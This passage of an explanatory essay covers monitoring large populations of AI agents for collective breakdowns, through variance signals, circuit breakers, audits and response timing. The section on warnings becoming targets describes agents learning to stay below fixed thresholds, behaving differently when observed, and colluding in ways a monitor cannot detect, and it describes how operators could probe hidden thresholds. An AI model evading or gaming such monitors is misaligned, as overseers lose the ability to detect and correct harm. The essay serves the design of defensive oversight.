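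The agents that fluctuate most are not necessarily the best to monitor either, because the error grows in proportion to the variance. Masuda and colleagues score each set of agents by how much its signal rises between two levels of pressure, relative to the uncertainty. In two of their three examples with a three-part chain, the best set had the smallest signal. Their method gave no advance warning when noise or a sudden shock caused the change, whichever parts they monitored.

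The best agents to watch can also depend on the direction of change. In *Early Warnings for Multistage Transitions in Dynamics on Networks* (2022), parts with few connections gave informative signals when the simulated system started in its upper state, but not when it started in its lower state.

Detecting agents that start acting in rhythm requires a different signal. For example, electric cars might all begin charging at ten o'clock. Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, simulated networks of 43 to 217 oscillators, each repeating a cycle at its own speed, and strengthened the connections between them until they synchronized. They monitored only three to five oscillators per network and applied TIPMOC, the method that looks for an accelerating rise.

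When Kato and Masuda chose at random which simulated oscillators to watch, the variance of each one's timing, after removing its average speed, gave a warning in 82% of runs. Choosing the oscillators with the fewest connections reduced this to 35%, and choosing those whose timing fluctuated most near the transition raised it to 100%. Identifying the ones that fluctuated most required observing every oscillator once, close to the transition. A more obvious signal, the variance of how closely the watched oscillators agreed, worked in at most 5% of runs. Kato and Masuda could not measure false alarms because every simulation headed towards synchronisation.

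#### Signals that appear only at the last moment

The warning may be present in a dashboard of thousands of measurements but hard to see. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* analyses a measurement that mixes the one weakening part of a system with other parts that fluctuate steadily. As in the fishery, the weakening part's variance is proportional to 1/√d, where d is the distance between the pressure and its limit.

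If an alarm goes off when the measured variance has risen by 50%, and the measurement contains only the weakening part, 44% of the original distance to the breaking point is left when it goes off. If that part supplied only a tenth of the variance at the start, its variance has to grow sixfold to raise the total by half, and by then less than 3% of the distance is left. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence of safety, and averaging more variables together can make it weaker.

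One remedy is to look for the strongest change instead of the average one. Suweis and D'Odorico (2014), in *Early Warning Signs in Social-Ecological Networks*, propose tracking the largest entry in the covariance matrix, which shows how strongly each pair of variables moves together. But 1,000 agents form almost 500,000 pairs, and with 50 observations, chance alone would give dozens of unrelated pairs a correlation above 0.5. The company would therefore have to compare the largest entry with its usual size in quiet periods.

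It may help to monitor the agents' behaviour as well as the resource they share. *Modelling coupled human–environment complexity for the future of the biosphere*, a review, reports that in many models of people using a natural resource, social signals predicted sudden changes much better than signals from the resource. It also reports that adding people to a model can weaken the usual signals. In the support company, the share of tickets that agents pass on without trying to solve them might rise well before the backlog does.

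### Who could run such a monitor?

Several groups have proposed monitoring large populations of agents, mostly to prevent crashes, collusion or dangerous new abilities. Hammond and others (2025) raised destabilising dynamics as a risk of multi-agent AI. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how this could happen in a market. Many shopping agents switch to the cheapest seller at once, the seller raises its price, and they all switch again. The report suggests requiring a delay between an agent's decision and its transaction, and monitoring how closely agents' actions are correlated.

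*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) proposes circuit breakers like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. Possible triggers include a rapid increase in transactions between agents and one group of agents taking over a resource. The response would start with higher transaction costs or limits on the fastest agents, and could end in a pause of all non-essential activity. Agents could resume only after someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

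For finance, *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for agents, suggests tracking agents' share of all transactions and how concentrated and correlated their activity is. It also calls for research into the level at which this activity threatens the whole system.

These proposals would supply much of the data for the fourth step of the monitor. But the triggers they list are mostly levels and rates of activity, which can look normal while a metric is becoming a worse measure of its goal. The proposals do not list slower recovery from a test disturbance or a widening proxy gap as triggers.

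Monitoring data is easiest to get when one company runs all the agents, a case Reid and colleagues distinguish from two harder ones. When several companies' agents share a platform, each company sees only its own agents, so the platform's rules would have to require companies to hand over their data. A company that gains from the agents' combined behaviour has little reason to volunteer that data. On the open internet, no organisation can require everyone to share data.

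Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million agents, but that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, an average of almost 90 agents each. A random sample of accounts would mostly contain agents whose owners have many, and the behaviour of agents with the same owner could be closely correlated. A monitor also couldn't tell from the number of accounts how many independent decision-makers there were. It would therefore need a reliable record of who owns each agent, which Reid and colleagues say no widely trusted body can yet provide.

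They also say that the infrastructure for monitoring populations of agents in open environments does not exist. Tomašev and colleagues say many of their own measures are not yet fully developed. Inside companies the need may still be small, because the businesses that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 often had several agents but rarely designed them to work together. That makes this a good time to record baselines.

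### When the warning becomes a target

A warning signal is also a metric, so it could fail in the same way as the metric it protects. If the support company penalises a team whenever its backlog exceeds 300 tickets, the team's easiest way to avoid the penalty is to mark old tickets as solved. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below any fixed threshold.

Individual agents have little reason to manipulate a signal that depends on the whole group. One agent in 1,000 can hardly change the backlog or the variance of the average, so it would bear all the drawbacks of behaving differently and get almost none of the benefit. The same imbalance that causes group overoptimisation also partly protects the signal. This protection disappears when one operator controls many agents or a developer trains them all to avoid alarms.

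#### Secret thresholds and audits

Tomašev and colleagues recommend changing the monitored quantities and hiding the exact triggers, as financial auditors do. Reid and colleagues also want to hide from participants what triggers a limit on shared resources. But an operator could still find a hidden, fixed threshold by varying its agents' activity and noting when restrictions begin. If each attempt halved the remaining range, about seven attempts would locate the threshold to within 1% of the original range. Changing the threshold prevents this, but makes it harder for honest operators to plan or to challenge a mistaken restriction.

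Secret audits work better if staff choose the sample after the agents have finished, because the agents cannot then give special treatment to the customers whom staff will phone. An agent could still learn to make every customer feel satisfied without solving their problem. The phone survey would then have the same error as the metric, even if the sample were secret. Publishing the results after every small change to the agents would also make the audit less reliable, just as repeated scoring makes a hidden test less reliable.

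Reid and colleagues suggest testing whether agents behave differently under observation. A tester tells an agent in one run that it is being monitored and in another that it isn't, and keeps everything else the same. A difference in behaviour is strong evidence of a problem, but the absence of one is weaker evidence that the agent is safe, because it might have recognised both runs as tests.

#### Random timing

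Test disturbances at random times are harder to prepare for, but a disturbance that is easy to measure is also easy to notice. If the daily number of tickets normally varies by about 32, a sudden batch of 100 stands out. A batch of 32 would blend in, but the company would need about ten of them to learn as much as from one batch of 100. If the agents are correlated and the daily variation is 105, even a batch of 100 will blend in, and a single test will reveal very little.

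#### Keeping the signal out of training

The most important precaution is never to reward agents for not triggering the signal. Reid and colleagues give this warning about monitoring agents' messages for collusion, because training agents against the monitor would encourage them to collude in ways it can't detect.

A developer can make this mistake without training on the signal. Suppose it has 100 versions of an agent, 20 of which would cause trouble in a large group. An alarm catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 8 of the others. If the developer discards every version that set off the alarm, 76 remain and only 4 are dangerous, which is an improvement. But the alarm missed those 4, and if it did so for a consistent reason, testing them again with the same alarm won't reveal them. New versions based on the survivors may also inherit whatever hid the danger.

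The developer could keep a second signal that plays no part in choosing versions and use it only to check the final population. This protection is temporary, because once someone withdraws a version because of the second signal, that signal also influences which versions survive. Any signal that people act on will eventually create some pressure to avoid it, so the monitor will need new audit questions and tests from time to time.

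### Acting too early or too late

Most alarms will be false if breakdowns are rare, but waiting for certainty can do more harm than responding to a false alarm when the damage is hard to reverse. Suppose the support company's agents start passing on 1,050 tickets a day when there is no backlog. The table shows how far the company would have to reduce that number to make the backlog shrink.

| Days at 1,050 tickets a day | Backlog | Tickets per day must fall below |
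|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 | 983 |
| 7 | 507 | 949 |
| 14 | 1,528 | 847 |
| 28 | 7,722 | 228 |

For the first week, returning to the earlier level of 950 tickets a day is enough to stop the backlog growing. After that, because of hysteresis, the backlog will keep growing even if the agents return to 950 a day. After four weeks, they would have to stop passing on almost four-fifths of the tickets to halt the growth.

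The statistical signals may be too slow for this. Fifty daily measurements take seven weeks to collect, and each hourly measurement would add much less information. At 900 tickets a day, the company can get a result from a test disturbance in about a day, even if it has to repeat the test a few times. For a fast-moving population, timing the recovery is probably more useful than waiting for a trend in variance.

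The company can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. If a small cut in the number of tickets costs one day's profit and a late repair costs twenty, the cut is worthwhile when the chance of a breakdown is above 5%. A shutdown that costs five days' profit is worthwhile only when the chance is above 25%. The company could therefore respond to a first alarm with a small cut and a larger audit, and remove agents or replace the metric only after a second, independent sign.

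The rule should also state when the restrictions end. The company should keep them in place until test disturbances clear as quickly as they did in the baseline and the audit shows that customers' problems are being solved again. A shrinking backlog is not enough, because the system may still be close to the level from which it can't recover. The company should then bring the agents back in small groups, repeating the test after each group.
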